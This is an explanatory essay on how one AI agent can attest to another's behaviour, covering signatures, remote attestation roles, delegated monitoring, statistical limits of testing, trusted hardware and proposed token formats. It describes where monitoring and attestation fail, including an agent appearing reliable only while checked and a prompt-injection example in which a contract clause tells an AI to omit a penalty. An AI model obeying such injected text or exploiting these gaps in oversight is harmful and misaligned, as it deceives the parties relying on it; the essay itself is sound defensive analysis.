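# Attestation between AI agents: how one system can vouch for another's behaviour, within what limits, and what happens when attestations are chained

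## What does it mean for one AI agent to attest to another?

An attestation between AI agents is a signed statement in which one agent vouches for another's behaviour to someone who cannot examine that other agent. The practice has a precedent in computer security, where machines send each other signed reports on the software they are running. Attestation matters for AI because agents have begun to hand work to agents that other companies built and operate.

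Suppose a company asks its agent, A, to review a supply contract. A delegates part of the analysis to B, an outside vendor's agent, and B delegates the clause summaries to C, a third firm's agent. A cannot observe C. A receives the analysis and the summaries with a signed statement from B that C summarised the clauses accurately and sent the contract text to nobody else. B is the vouching agent, C is the subject agent, and A is the relying party, which must decide how much to rely on the statement before the company commits to the contract.

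A holds the contract, so it could compare the summaries with the clauses, although checking every one would mean redoing C's work. But A cannot tell from the summaries whether C passed the text to someone else. For that part of the statement, A depends entirely on B, and it is unclear how B would know.

An agent here is a language model running in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how the model plans a way to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Software that the report calls the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and further software, the scaffold, supplies tools and memory. So "C" is shorthand for a model plus a good deal of code. All of it affects what C does, and the firm that runs C can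 change any of it overnight. If one company ran all three agents, it could read C's logs or switch C off. But when agents belong to different companies, Reid and colleagues point out, their interactions can produce failures that no single organisation's controls cover.

An agent calls tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). It hands tasks to other agents through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, stresses that A2A's design assumes the other agent is opaque. The client gets a public description of that agent (its "agent card"), an identifier for the task, and a series of states such as working, completed or failed. It does not get the agent's tools,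 memory, model or plan, so it has very little to inspect. This is deliberate. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* listed cooperation without access to internal state among the protocol's goals, and a vendor with trade secrets would be unlikely to join on other terms.

### What a signature proves

B has a pair of keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that anyone may hold. To sign a statement *m*, B's software computes a short fingerprint of it, *H(m)*, and combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce a signature *s*. A then checks *s* against *m* and the public key. Unless someone has broken the cryptography, the check succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly this *m*, so it fails if even one word of the statement has changed.

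If the check succeeds, A knows that whoever holds B's private key signed this text and that nobody has changed it since. A also needs a reason to believe that the key is B's, usually a certificate from an authority that A already trusts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, names a further benefit, non-repudiation, which means that B cannot plausibly deny the statement later. None of this shows whether C summarised the clauses accurately, because the truth of *m* is not an input to the check. B could sign "C sent the contract text to nobody else" without having looked, and the signature would still verify.

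In *Agent Identity Framework*, Sharif (2026) draws the same conclusion about attestations in general. The document is an individual draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, and it has no formal standing there. Sharif observes that a compromised agent, or one with a malicious operator, can issue attestations about anything, and they will be "cryptographically valid but semantically false". Sharif therefore distinguishes attestation, a claim whose value depends on who makes it, from evidence, which anyone can check without trusting whoever produced it. For example, an agent's own report that it ran a database query is an attestation, while a chain of cryptographic fingerprints of each request and response is evidence.

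Most of what B could learn about C falls outside that strict definition of evidence. If B gives C ten test clauses and marks the answers, the marks are evidence in the ordinary sense of a measurement, log or test result that supports an attestation. But A still has to trust B to have run the test and reported the marks honestly.

The signature is still useful. Without it, B could disown the statement once a leak came to light, and A would have nothing to show an arbitrator. Much of the current infrastructure lacks signatures altogether. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers in April 2026 and found that 99.4 per cent had no cryptographic identity checks, no message signing and no protection against replayed messages. The count should be treated with some caution because it is Sharif's own, and Sharif writes for a security company. A2A is further along in one respect. A September 2026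 guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the protocol, shows developers how to sign an agent card and check the signature. But a card is a vendor's description of its own product, so A could use a valid signature on C's card to confirm who published the description, but not to find out how C treated the contract.

### The roles in remote attestation

Security engineers already have a vocabulary for part of this. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), published by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues in 2023, sets it out. The document has IETF consensus, but it is informational and not an internet standard. Its subject is narrower than the behaviour of AI agents. It covers how one machine, such as a hospital system, can check whether another is in the state it should be in before sending it patient records. Four of its roles matter for the contract review.

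| Role in RFC 9334 | What the role involves | In the contract review |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | C |
| Verifier | Appraises that evidence against a policy and issues an attestation result | B |
| Relying party | Applies its own policy to the result and makes a decision | A |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's capabilities, such as collecting and signing evidence; typically a manufacturer | The firm that built C |

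Confusingly, the attester is the system being examined, which here is C. B, which vouches for C, is a verifier as long as it appraises something C has supplied. If B examines nothing and vouches that C is a sound product whose logs should be believed, it is acting as an endorser, and A should know which role B is playing.

The fit is imperfect because, in RFC 9334, the evidence comes from the attester, which contains a component built to take measurements and sign them. An opaque agent may supply no such evidence. B then has to collect evidence itself, by reading C's summaries or asking C test questions, and also appraise it. Birkholz and colleagues allow one entity to hold any combination of roles, so B may do both. But A loses a safeguard, because the same agent gathers the evidence and judges it.

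The architecture also doesn't specify what B should compare its observations with. A verifier normally holds reference values, such as the known-good fingerprint of a piece of software. Birkholz and colleagues define these values broadly enough to cover any sort of comparison, and they count telemetry and inferences as evidence. A test score could therefore in principle be used as evidence, but somebody would still have to decide what score counts as accurate summarising.

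Evidence and results can also travel by different routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester receives the verifier's result and shows it to whoever asks, as a traveller shows a passport. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier it chooses, as an employer contacts an applicant's former school. The contract review follows neither model, because B sends its result straight to A. A has not chosen the verifier and never holds the evidence, so it cannot get a second opinion. If B had given the result to C instead, C could also have shown it to its next client, for a job B knew nothing about. This is one reason an attestation needs explicit limits on its scope.

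A can ask for more assurance about B. RFC 9334 describes a relying party A that first makes a verifier B act as an attester. If A finds B trustworthy, it may then accept B's results about other systems. This gives A confidence that it is dealing with the authentic B and that no malware has tampered with it, but B can still be a poor judge of clause summaries. RFC 9334 also distinguishes trustworthiness from trust. Here, trustworthiness is a quality of C, while trust is a choice that A must still make, even when B's statement informs it.

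### Neighbouring notions

Several other mechanisms operate on the same three agents, and people can easily take one of them for an attestation.

Authentication lets A confirm that a message comes from B and not from an impostor. Authorisation determines what C may open, such as this contract but not the rest of the company's archive. Sharif puts them in separate layers of the framework, below attestation. This makes sense because C can be the agent it appears to be and have permission to read the contract, yet still leave out the indemnity clause.

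In delegation, B gives C the summaries to write and the authority that the work requires. Tomašev and colleagues hold that B must pass on only a subset of its own access, a rule called attenuation, so C may read the clauses but gets no control over B's account. They add that an agent may have the skill and permissions for a task without knowing enough to judge whether other agents are fit for it. Before such an agent delegates further, it may need an outside verifier to approve the transfer of permissions. Trust in an agent's judgement of other agents is called referral trust. A cannot simply infer it from the quality of B's own work, because B could be an excellent contract analyst but a bad judge of C.

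B monitors C while C works or just afterwards. It might ask for status updates, read intermediate drafts or look only at the finished summaries. Monitoring gives B evidence, and an attestation is the statement B signs based on that evidence. But B can also monitor C closely and report nothing to A, or sign a favourable statement without having monitored C at all. The kind of monitoring also limits what B can honestly sign. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish black-box monitoring, where the observer sees only inputs, outputs and their direct consequences, from white-box monitoring, where it can inspect the agent's internal states and decision logic. Black-box monitoring of C would support a statement about the summaries, but would give B very little basis for a statement about where else the contract text went.

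Reputation is C's record over many jobs, such as several hundred clause summaries for other clients with few complaints. Tomašev and colleagues define it as an agent's public, verifiable history, and define a delegating agent's trust as a private threshold that varies with the task. C's record may be good enough for a routine lease but not for a contract on which the company's survival depends. An agent can also build a good record by accepting only easy work. B's attestation covers C's conduct on this contract, which is narrower but often more useful. Attestations can also contribute to reputation. In one design that Tomašev and colleagues consider, reputation is a portfolio of signed credentials from other agents, each tied to a particular kind of task.

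### The proposal that B watch C

Tomašev and colleagues give several reasons why it may not be feasible for A to monitor C directly instead of relying on attestation. A has a contract with B, and B has one with C, but A has none with C, so C has no obligation to give A access. B may not want to expose its supplier to its client. The agents may use different monitoring protocols, or may have agreed on different levels of monitoring because their reputations differ. Each link in the chain can also have its own privacy constraints. These obstacles are mostly commercial, and better technology would not remove them.

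They instead propose "transitive accountability via attestation". B monitors C, writes and signs a summary of C's performance, and includes it in the status update that B already sends to A. A monitors B's ability to monitor C, rather than monitoring C directly. Their example report has three items: the sub-task is complete, the quality score is 0.87, and the work used five GPU-hours.

In that specimen, B can see for itself that the summaries have arrived. The figure for GPU-hours most likely comes from C's own meter, so B would be repeating C's claim. The score of 0.87 is a judgement, and A cannot use it without the scoring rule. It might mean that 13 per cent of the summaries contain a mistake, or that all of them are slightly lacking in detail. The difference matters a lot in a contract review, because one missing liability clause can outweigh forty good summaries.

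Tomašev and colleagues write that delegated monitoring works only if A can trust B's verification capabilities, and that a trusted third party can ensure this by certifying B's monitoring processes. "Ensure" seems too strong, because a certificate is another signed statement from another party that A has to trust, and it would describe B's general procedures, not whether B followed them on this contract. They also don't give a test that B would have to pass. The chain of trust can end only at a trust anchor, a party that A trusts without further attestation. In RFC 9334, this means a public key that A stored beforehand, together with data that limit the kinds of information on which the key's owner counts as an authority.

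Their scheme uses attestations again when the work is finished. B checks C's summaries, builds its analysis on them, and delivers the result to A with the whole chain of attestations. A verifies B's own work and then verifies that B properly verified C's, by checking a signed attestation "from C that B provides". The paper is unclear here about who signs what. In the monitoring scheme B signs a report about C, but here the attestation comes from C. In a neighbouring passage, the delegating agent issues a credential to the agent that did the work, certifying that it completed a given task on a given date to a given specification, which would make B the signatory again. The difference matters to A because a statement by C about C is only a self-report. Whoever signed, a valid signature shows A that somebody made a statement and stands behind it, but it doesn't show that B checked C properly.

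If C's error costs A's owner money, A holds B liable under their contract, and B seeks recourse from C under a separate one. B is therefore liable for the work it vouches for, so its operator has good reason to check C's summaries before delivery, and equally good reason to keep quiet about a fault that surfaces later.

All of this is still a design, and Tomašev and colleagues ran no experiments, so their paper gives no estimate of how often B would catch a careless C. They also found that existing protocols aren't ready for it. By their account, A2A would accept a task marked as completed without further verification, and it has no standard place for a chain of digital signatures. B could still put its statement in an A2A message, since Ghumare lists structured data among the things a message can carry. But A would need to know in advance how to read the statement, and in particular what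 B commits itself to when it signs the word "accurately".

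## What can be claimed about an agent's behaviour?

When B signs the sentence "C summarised the clauses accurately", it vouches for one completed job. A may also infer that C is usually accurate, that it will be accurate on next month's contracts, or even that it means well. B would need different evidence for each of these claims. They all concern C's behavioural state, meaning how C acts, or is disposed to act, in a given configuration and period. The table lists six kinds of claim, ordered by how far each goes beyond what anyone has observed.

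| Kind of claim | What B might sign | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | "At 09:00 C was running this model with this system prompt and these three tools." | The software and settings on C's servers matched the description at 09:00. |
| Past action | "C returned these forty summaries at 09:20." | It did. |
| Rule-keeping over a recorded period | "C sent no client's text to an outside address in September." | No such transfer happened in September, whether or not a log would show it. |
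| Success rate | "C summarises clauses in supply contracts correctly 90 per cent of the time." | Over a long run of such clauses, C gets 90 per cent right by a stated scoring rule. |
| Future behaviour | "C will summarise next month's contracts accurately." | C does so next month. |
| Aims | "C is not trying to favour the other side." | Whatever drives C's choices is not directed at that end. |

A configuration consists of the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the tools. B can describe these exactly, and a fingerprint of each file would show whether the description matches. The evidence might be a declaration by C's operator or a measurement by special hardware. But a description of the configuration doesn't establish how C behaves, so A could know all of C's weights and still not know whether the summaries are good.

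B often has the evidence for claims about C's past actions. B has the forty summaries and can compare each one with its clause. Showing that something did not happen is much harder. B needs only one record to prove that C sent a message, but a complete record of every channel to prove that C sent none.

The difficulty grows when B vouches for C's behaviour over a whole month. A September log that shows no outside transfers supports the claim only if the log would have recorded any that occurred. B also has to interpret the rule. If C sent a French clause to a translation service that its operator rents, B must decide whether that service counts as an outside address. Two honest agents could decide this differently and sign opposite statements based on the same log.

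When B reports a success rate, it goes from describing past events to claiming a tendency, and it has to say what that tendency covers. If C gets 270 of 300 test clauses right, the observed rate is 90 per cent, and the usual 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate runs from about 86 to 93 per cent. The interval applies only to clauses like the ones B used. The rate does not show which errors C makes, and the quality score of 0.87 in the specimen report from Tomašev and colleagues has the same limitation.

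A claim about what C will do next month is a forecast, and it also assumes that nothing relevant will change. B can promise to pay A if C fails, which compensates A but doesn't improve its knowledge of C. Someone can also make the failure difficult. For example, if C's operator blocks all network traffic except to B, the claim that C will not send the text elsewhere depends on the block and much less on a prediction about C.

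Aims are the hardest to vouch for, because people disagree about whether a language model has any and what would count as having one. By vouching for C's aims, B might mean only that C's choices, over many varied situations, do not consistently benefit the other side. Evidence for that could come from C's conduct in those situations, the reasoning it writes out, or measurements of its internal workings. But C would produce the same accurate summaries whether it were disposed to serve A or to look reliable while B is checking. B does better to sign only what it observed.

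### From attesting code to attesting behaviour

Computer scientists faced a simpler version of this problem more than twenty years ago. In the remote attestation of the time, a chip checked a fingerprint of the first software to start, and each layer of software then signed a fingerprint of the layer above it, up to the application. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) objected that the remote party wants to know how a program behaves but learns only which program is running. It has to trust the vendor about the program's behaviour, since a valid fingerprint doesn't rule out serious bugs.

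Haldar and colleagues also considered the method impractical on ordinary computers. Vendors constantly release patches and users install them in different combinations, so the number of legitimate versions of a program grows exponentially and any list of approved fingerprints will always be out of date.

Their alternative relies on a virtual machine, a program that runs other programs, as the Java virtual machine runs Java code. The remote party still uses fingerprints to check the virtual machine and everything beneath it. The virtual machine then examines or supervises the application on the remote party's behalf, and attests to what it found. It can examine the application because portable code like Java's keeps a good deal of readable structure, including the types of data that each function accepts. It can also supervise the application, which runs entirely under its control.

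One of the two prototypes dealt with a file-sharing network modelled on Gnutella, where machines accepted each other's messages without checking them. An attacker could flood a victim with requests by faking search results that all pointed to it. To prevent this, the remote party sent the client a small program, a "protocol watcher", that inspected the client's outgoing messages. It checked that the client gave its own address when announcing itself, and that any file it offered existed on its disk. An exchange of 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the watcher.

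The other prototype concerned a volunteer project that searches for very large prime numbers. The project's server has to decide which computers are precise enough for which calculations. In Haldar and colleagues' prototype, the server sent a set of arithmetic tests, and the virtual machine ran them and signed the results. B does something similar when it gives C test clauses. The researchers had no trusted hardware for either prototype, so the chain of signatures began in the operating system. The experiments show that simple checks of behaviour can add little overhead, but not how the full chain would hold up against an attacker.

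*Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (Sadeghi and Stüble, 2004) proposes letting a remote party learn that a machine has a property *P*, such as strict separation between programs, without learning its configuration *S*. If the exact configuration is visible, a film distributor can refuse to serve customers who run Linux, and an attacker can tell which weaknesses to try.

In their basic scheme, a trusted third party evaluates *S* and signs a certificate that *S* has *P*. When a remote party asks about *P*, the chip checks that the certificate covers the configuration it measured at start-up. It then signs *P* together with a fresh random number, which stops anyone from reusing an old answer. The reasoning has this form:

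- The machine started in configuration *S*.
- Configuration *S* has property *P*.
- Therefore the machine has property *P*.

The chip can establish how the machine started. The link between *S* and *P* depends entirely on the third party, and Sadeghi and Stüble treat how to evaluate a property as outside the scope of their paper. They suggest something like the Common Criteria, under which evaluators examine a product against a published security profile. They concede that deriving properties directly from a configuration is "difficult, if not impossible" in practice, though they hoped that software carrying its own mathematical proofs might eventually help with some properties.

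*Property-based Remote Attestation* (Bechtold, 2005) observed that both proposals keep the detailed configuration from the remote party, but that Sadeghi and Stüble do so by translating properties into configurations and back. For A, it matters when the behaviour is checked. In Haldar and colleagues' proposal, the virtual machine checks the program directly, if necessary while the program runs. In Sadeghi and Stüble's, a third party assesses the behaviour beforehand, and the chip only confirms that the assessment applies to this machine.

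### What fails for a language model

Even if C ran on such a virtual machine and held such a certificate, A could not conclude that the summaries were accurate.

Haldar and colleagues assumed that a program's structure reveals something useful about its behaviour. This holds for C's harness, which is ordinary software. But the wording of a summary comes from the model, which uses one fairly short routine to combine the input with an enormous collection of numbers, its weights. The routine is the same whether the result is right or wrong. Analysing the code can establish that the model returns text, but not that the text will mention the indemnity clause, and nobody has a method for determining that from the weights.

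Both proposals also need a property that can be stated precisely. A few lines of code can check whether a message contains the sender's own address. There is no such check for "accurate", because a summary always leaves something out and a reader has to judge whether the omission matters. Sadeghi and Stüble found that content providers could not formally specify even the simpler properties they wanted. B can replace "accurate" with a scoring rule, for example that each summary must name every party, sum and deadline in the clause, and then attest honestly to the score. But a summary that names all of them and reverses who pays whom would still get full marks.

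The certificate also assumes that a configuration either has the property or lacks it. But a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so C may summarise the same clause well on Monday and badly on Tuesday with no change to its files. An evaluator could at best certify how often C summarises well. Sadeghi and Stüble handle updates with a new certificate stating that the new configuration has the same property as the old one. For C, that would require new tests whenever the operator rewrites a line of the prompt. If the operator can also switch twenty tools on or off independently, the tools alone allow more than a million configurations (2²⁰).

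Supervision carries over to AI agents much better than analysis does. A protocol watcher in C's harness could compare the destination of each outgoing message with a list of permitted addresses, without needing to understand the model. This would help B vouch that C sent the text to nobody else, the part of B's statement that looked hopeless in the contract review. Haldar and colleagues mention a stronger tool as future work, an analysis that follows confidential data through a program to show that none of it leaks.

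This depends on two large conditions: C's operator has to let the watcher in, and no permitted recipient can forward the text to somebody else. If both hold, B may have better grounds for vouching for where the contract went than for C's understanding of it. If B sees only C's output, B may be better placed to vouch for C's understanding.

### Three hundred clean trials

B cannot derive C's accuracy from C's weights, so it has to test C. Suppose B gives C 300 clauses to summarise, checks every summary, counts each omitted liability as a violation, and finds no violations. B can then calculate how high C's violation rate could plausibly still be.

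Let *p* be the chance that C commits a violation on any one clause. If the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. B now asks how large *p* could be if a clean run is to have at least a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So B can state, with 95 per cent confidence, that the violation rate is below about 1 per cent. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper bound at roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

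A rate of 1 per cent still means about ten violations in the next 1,000 clauses, and fifteen would not be surprising. If C summarises forty clauses for each contract, it would omit about one liability in every two or three contracts. The true rate may be far lower, since 1 per cent is an upper bound, and running more trials would lower that bound only slowly.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the violation rate (95 per cent confidence) | Average violations in 1,000 later tasks at that rate |
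|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 per cent | 260 |
| 100 | 3 per cent | 30 |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 0.1 |

The ten test clauses that B used in the earlier example therefore prove very little. Testing for rare and serious failures takes many trials even under ideal conditions. A also cannot conclude from the 300 trials that C is better than an agent with a known low failure rate, because an agent that omits a liability once in 1,000 clauses would pass the same test about 74 per cent of the time.

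The 95 per cent figure means that an agent with a rate of 1 per cent would produce 300 clean results only about one time in twenty. It is not the probability that C's rate is below 1 per cent, which would depend on what A believed about C beforehand. If B tested twenty agents with a rate of 1 per cent, it should expect one of them to pass by luck. If B then vouched for that one without mentioning the other nineteen, its attestation would badly mislead A even though every number in it was correct. A therefore needs to know how many agents B tested, and whether B ran the test on C more than once.

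The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose B took its 300 clauses from ten contracts, thirty from each, and C handles either all of a contract's clauses properly or none. B then has only ten independent observations, and the bound goes back up to 26 per cent. Real cases will usually lie in between. If C's operator has removed all randomness from the model, 300 runs on one clause count as a single observation.

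The later tasks must also come from the same distribution as the tests. B may have tested C on short English leases, while A's supply contract has long annexes and refers to Swiss law. The bound then doesn't apply to A's contract, and there is no standard correction that would extend it. The problem is worse when somebody chooses the input on purpose. If the other party to the contract knows which phrasing makes C overlook a penalty, it will use that phrasing every time, and an average over ordinary clauses won't predict the result.

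C must stay the same agent throughout, which is harder than it sounds, and B must notice violations. If B misses half of them, the ceiling doubles to about 2 per cent. B might notice no violations of the claim that C sent the text to nobody else, because B sees only the summaries. In that case, even 30,000 clean trials put no bound on how often C leaks.

### After the check

Security engineers speak of a gap between time of check and time of use, during which the thing that was checked may change. *Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in its definition of an agent. An agent's choice of model, tools and prompt template can change independently of its program file, and usually change more often than the underlying platform. The document is an individual draft from March 2026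 and lists requirements, not test results. C's program file could therefore keep the same fingerprint for a year while its operator replaces the model, tools and prompt template that determine how C summarises.

C can change between B's test and A's contract in several ways:

- The company that supplies the model updates it, possibly without C's operator having asked for a change.
- The operator edits the prompt. An instruction to keep every summary under fifty words would save money and cost A some exceptions and provisos.
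- The operator adds a tool. With web search, C can put a sentence from the contract into a query and so send it to a search company.
- C stores notes from earlier jobs. A client who preferred summaries without legal detail may have left C with a note to that effect.
- C reads the contract, and the contract itself influences what C does next.

Mihalcea and colleagues point out that evidence collected when a connection opens reflects only that moment. They want the relying party to be able to request new evidence during the connection. In one of their examples, an AI agent must prove its current state before a remote service authorises a sensitive action. This would help detect a new model, an edited prompt or an added tool, provided the evidence covers them. The evidence could also cover C's stored notes, but these may change with every job. B would then know that the notes differ from the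 ones it tested, but not whether the difference matters.

A measurement of C taken one second before it opened the contract would be correct, but it would not protect C from what the contract says. The other party might have hidden a sentence in clause 14 telling any AI system to leave out the penalty in clause 15. This is called prompt injection, and it works when a model treats text in a document as an instruction. C can't avoid this risk by refusing new input, because reading the contract is its job.

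Sadeghi and Stüble noted that the hardware scheme they were criticising required that nobody could overwrite a machine's state after the measurement. They thought this condition was hard to meet because attackers could exploit bugs in operating systems, so they proposed a small, well-protected core of software. Such a core can stop an intruder from altering C's program. But a language model's behaviour normally changes in response to text it receives after the check, and there may be no bug to fix.

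None of this affects B's claim about work that C has finished. If B checked the forty summaries against the clauses and found them accurate, they remain accurate whatever C's operator does tonight. But if A uses that claim as a reason to send C another contract, A is also assuming that C will behave as it did when it wrote those summaries.

### A registry that leaves behaviour out

On 12 May 2026, NTT Docomo Business, a Japanese telecommunications company, announced a trial of a prototype registry for AI agents, Mynavi News reported. Providers register their agents' cards, and the registry is meant to confirm that the issuer is genuine and to expose impersonation or tampering. Other parties can then check an agent's attributes through Verifiable Credentials, a standard format for digital certificates. The company is cautious and does not promise that registered agents will behave well.

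The attributes include the agent's developer and operator, the country where it runs, the operator's policy on reusing data, and the agent's authority to make payments or to open data. The company aims to make these facts verifiable and states explicitly that it does not directly guarantee the agent's behaviour. The announcement marks the start of the trial, so it contains no results on how well the registry detects false entries.

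If C were in this registry, A could confirm which firm operates C and that C has permission to open client contracts. A would then know whom to pursue if the text of A's contract turned up elsewhere. A could also read the firm's data policy, but that entry, like a signed agent card, would show only what the firm has declared, not how C treated the contract.

NTT Docomo Business treats controlling an agent's behaviour as separate from verifying its identity. In October 2026 it presented a broader plan, Trusted Data Fabric, for release in stages from the end of its 2026 financial year. According to IT Leaders' *自律化するAIのリスクをどう防ぐ？* (2026), one part of the plan provides verifiable identity and delegation, another protects sensitive data, and a third controls what AI systems decide and do. For the third part, the company has signed an agreement with IBM Japan, and the work includes ways for companies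 to track when and how their agents are used and to audit them continuously.

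## What can hardware and signed records prove?

C's operator can declare whatever it likes in a registry. But B can check part of the declaration if C runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that isolates code from the rest of the machine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys six platforms that provide such environments. These platforms aim to shield the code even from the operating system and the hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to run many customers' virtual machines on one computer. Without that protection, a cloud administrator could read the contract in C's memory.

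The platforms differ in how much they protect. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which can hold C's harness, tools and prompt together. A large model usually runs on graphics processors, which need protection too. Of the six platforms, Forough and colleagues identify only Nvidia's H100 as extending protection to the graphics processor's memory.

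### Checking a machine from a distance

Suppose C runs in a protected virtual machine, and B wants to know what is in it before sending the contract. Before the machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software and settings that will be in memory at launch. It takes them piece by piece, and each value depends on the one before:

*Mᵢ* = *H*(*Mᵢ₋₁* ‖ *xᵢ*)

Here *H* is the fingerprint function, *xᵢ* is the next piece, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Changing one line of the harness changes the final value, *M*. But *M* covers only what the machine loads at launch, so if the harness fetches its system prompt from a database an hour later, *M* will be the same whatever the prompt contains.

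B also needs a reason to believe that *M* is genuine. The processor holds a private key that the software running on it cannot read, and the manufacturer has issued a certificate for the matching public key. B therefore has to trust AMD or Intel, as well as the component that takes the first measurements, which RFC 9334 calls the "root of trust".

A genuine report could still be months old, so B sends the machine a random number *n* that it has never used before. In simplified form, the processor then signs

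*s* = Sign(*k*, *M* ‖ *v* ‖ *n* ‖ *H*(*p*))

where *k* is its private key, *v* is the version of its firmware, and *p* is a public key that the virtual machine has just generated. B rejects any report that lacks *n*, so nobody can replay an old one. The key *p* guards against a different trick, in which an unprotected machine forwards B's challenge to a protected one and presents the answer as its own. If B encrypts the contract with *p*, only the protected machine can open it.

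B next compares *M* with its reference values, the fingerprints it will accept, and checks whether firmware version *v* has known flaws. How much B learns depends on where the reference values come from. If C's operator publishes the code, and B can rebuild it and get the same *M*, B can read the exact code C is running. If the operator supplies only the fingerprint, a match shows that C runs the version its operator approved, but B still doesn't know what that version does.

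A verifier can get these steps wrong. Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, sent reports from a security chip emulated in software to Project Veraison, an open-source verifier. Veraison approved a machine in the expected state and rejected one whose measurement differed from the reference value. It also rejected a report in which Sokolov had altered a single byte. But the scheme Veraison used for these reports, a community-maintained reference implementation and not a production service, never compared the random number in the report with the one in the challenge. Sokolov concludes that the verifier could therefore have approved an old report, but did not submit one. Because the chip was emulated, the run tested the logic of the checks and not any physical protection.

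### What B can sign after the check

B can now truthfully sign something like this: "At 09:00 a genuine AMD processor reported that it had started a virtual machine with fingerprint *M*. The report answered a challenge I had sent two seconds earlier. *M* is the value that C's operator publishes for version 3.2 of C." If B attaches the report, A can check the manufacturer's certificate and the signature for itself, but it can't check the time this way because only B knows when it picked the random number.

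B can vouch for more if it has read the code of version 3.2. For example, if the code includes a filter that blocks all traffic except to B, and gives the operator no way to log in and switch it off, B has good grounds to state that C sent the contract text to nobody else. Without the hardware, B would have to take the operator's word that the filter was there.

Many agents don't run their own model, though. Their harness sends each prompt over the internet to the company that does, so the contract would routinely leave the protected machine. B would have to name that company as an exception, and A would want to know what happens to the text there. Forough and colleagues point out more generally that protecting one component does not protect the rest of an agent's pipeline, since stored memory, tools and messages to other agents may all cross the boundary. They also note that much of the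 existing evidence comes from systems that answer a single request in isolation, and applies only partly to agents.

The check can also become outdated, because a program can change after it is checked. Continuous attestation of running software "remains largely undefined", according to *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, an announcement from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE's draft specification, *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), covers the state of the platform and the software image, and adds evidence about the operating system's core and the processes that run on it. This evidence could expose an intruder who altered C's program after launch, but even perfect continuous attestation would give B no basis for using the word "accurately".

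### Proving the calculation

Anyone who relies on this hardware has to trust its manufacturer. The hardware can also leak information through side channels, such as the time an operation takes. A zero-knowledge proof of inference avoids both problems by giving B a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output.

C's operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. Whenever C summarises a clause, its software also produces a proof that there are weights *w* that match the commitment, and that running the model with *w* on the text *x* gives the summary *y*. To do so, the software rewrites the model's calculation as a very long list of additions and multiplications and proves that the numbers satisfy every one of them. B can check the proof using only the commitment, *x* and *y*, without seeing the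 weights or repeating the calculation.

If the model chooses words partly at random, the statement must also fix the random numbers in advance. Otherwise C's operator could rerun the model until it produced a result the operator liked, and prove only that run.

The main obstacle is computing time. A large model performs billions of operations for each word, and the prover has to do cryptographic work on top of them, so generating a proof for a summary takes much longer than writing the summary. Forough and colleagues report that two other cryptographic techniques, fully homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation, which keep data secret during a calculation, make the calculation roughly 100 to 10,000 times slower. They consider both impractical for interactive use of models with billions of parameters. These figures do not apply to proofs of inference, which use different methods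 for a different purpose.

A proof would catch an operator that advertises an expensive model but runs a cheap one. It would not show that the expensive model summarises well. It also covers only the model's calculation, so B would not learn whether the harness sent the text elsewhere.

### A token for AI agents

Hardware reports normally contain fingerprints of software and nothing specific to AI. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes extra fields for the Entity Attestation Token, an existing IETF format. Like Sokolov's proposal, it is an individual Internet-Draft and carries no IETF endorsement. Such drafts lapse after six months unless updated, and the February 2026 version lapsed on 27 August.

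The proposed fields rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Field | Content | What B could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | Fingerprint of the weights and architecture | Whether the file matches a known model |
| Training data | An identifier for the dataset | Only that somebody has named a dataset, unless a record of the training supports it |
| Input policy | Fingerprint of the rules on what the agent may take in | Which rules apply, but not whether C kept them |
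| Data retention | A phrase such as "none", "session" or "24h" | What the operator has declared, unless the measured code enforces it |
| Allowed interfaces | A list of addresses that C may call | What C may do, but not what it did |

Messous and colleagues present the fields as measurable and cryptographically verifiable. That is fair for the model hash, but a signature on the word "none" doesn't stop C's operator from keeping the contract. The system prompt and the tools don't have their own fields, which leaves a large gap for now, though Messous and colleagues mention both as possible future additions.

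The draft does improve on self-reporting in one respect, because the model hash comes from the layer beneath the agent and not from the agent itself. The hardware measures the protected environment, which measures the model file and the agent's settings. The draft nests tokens to match these layers, and each token may have a different signer. If one nested token fails its check, the verifier must reject the whole set unless its policy allows partial trust.

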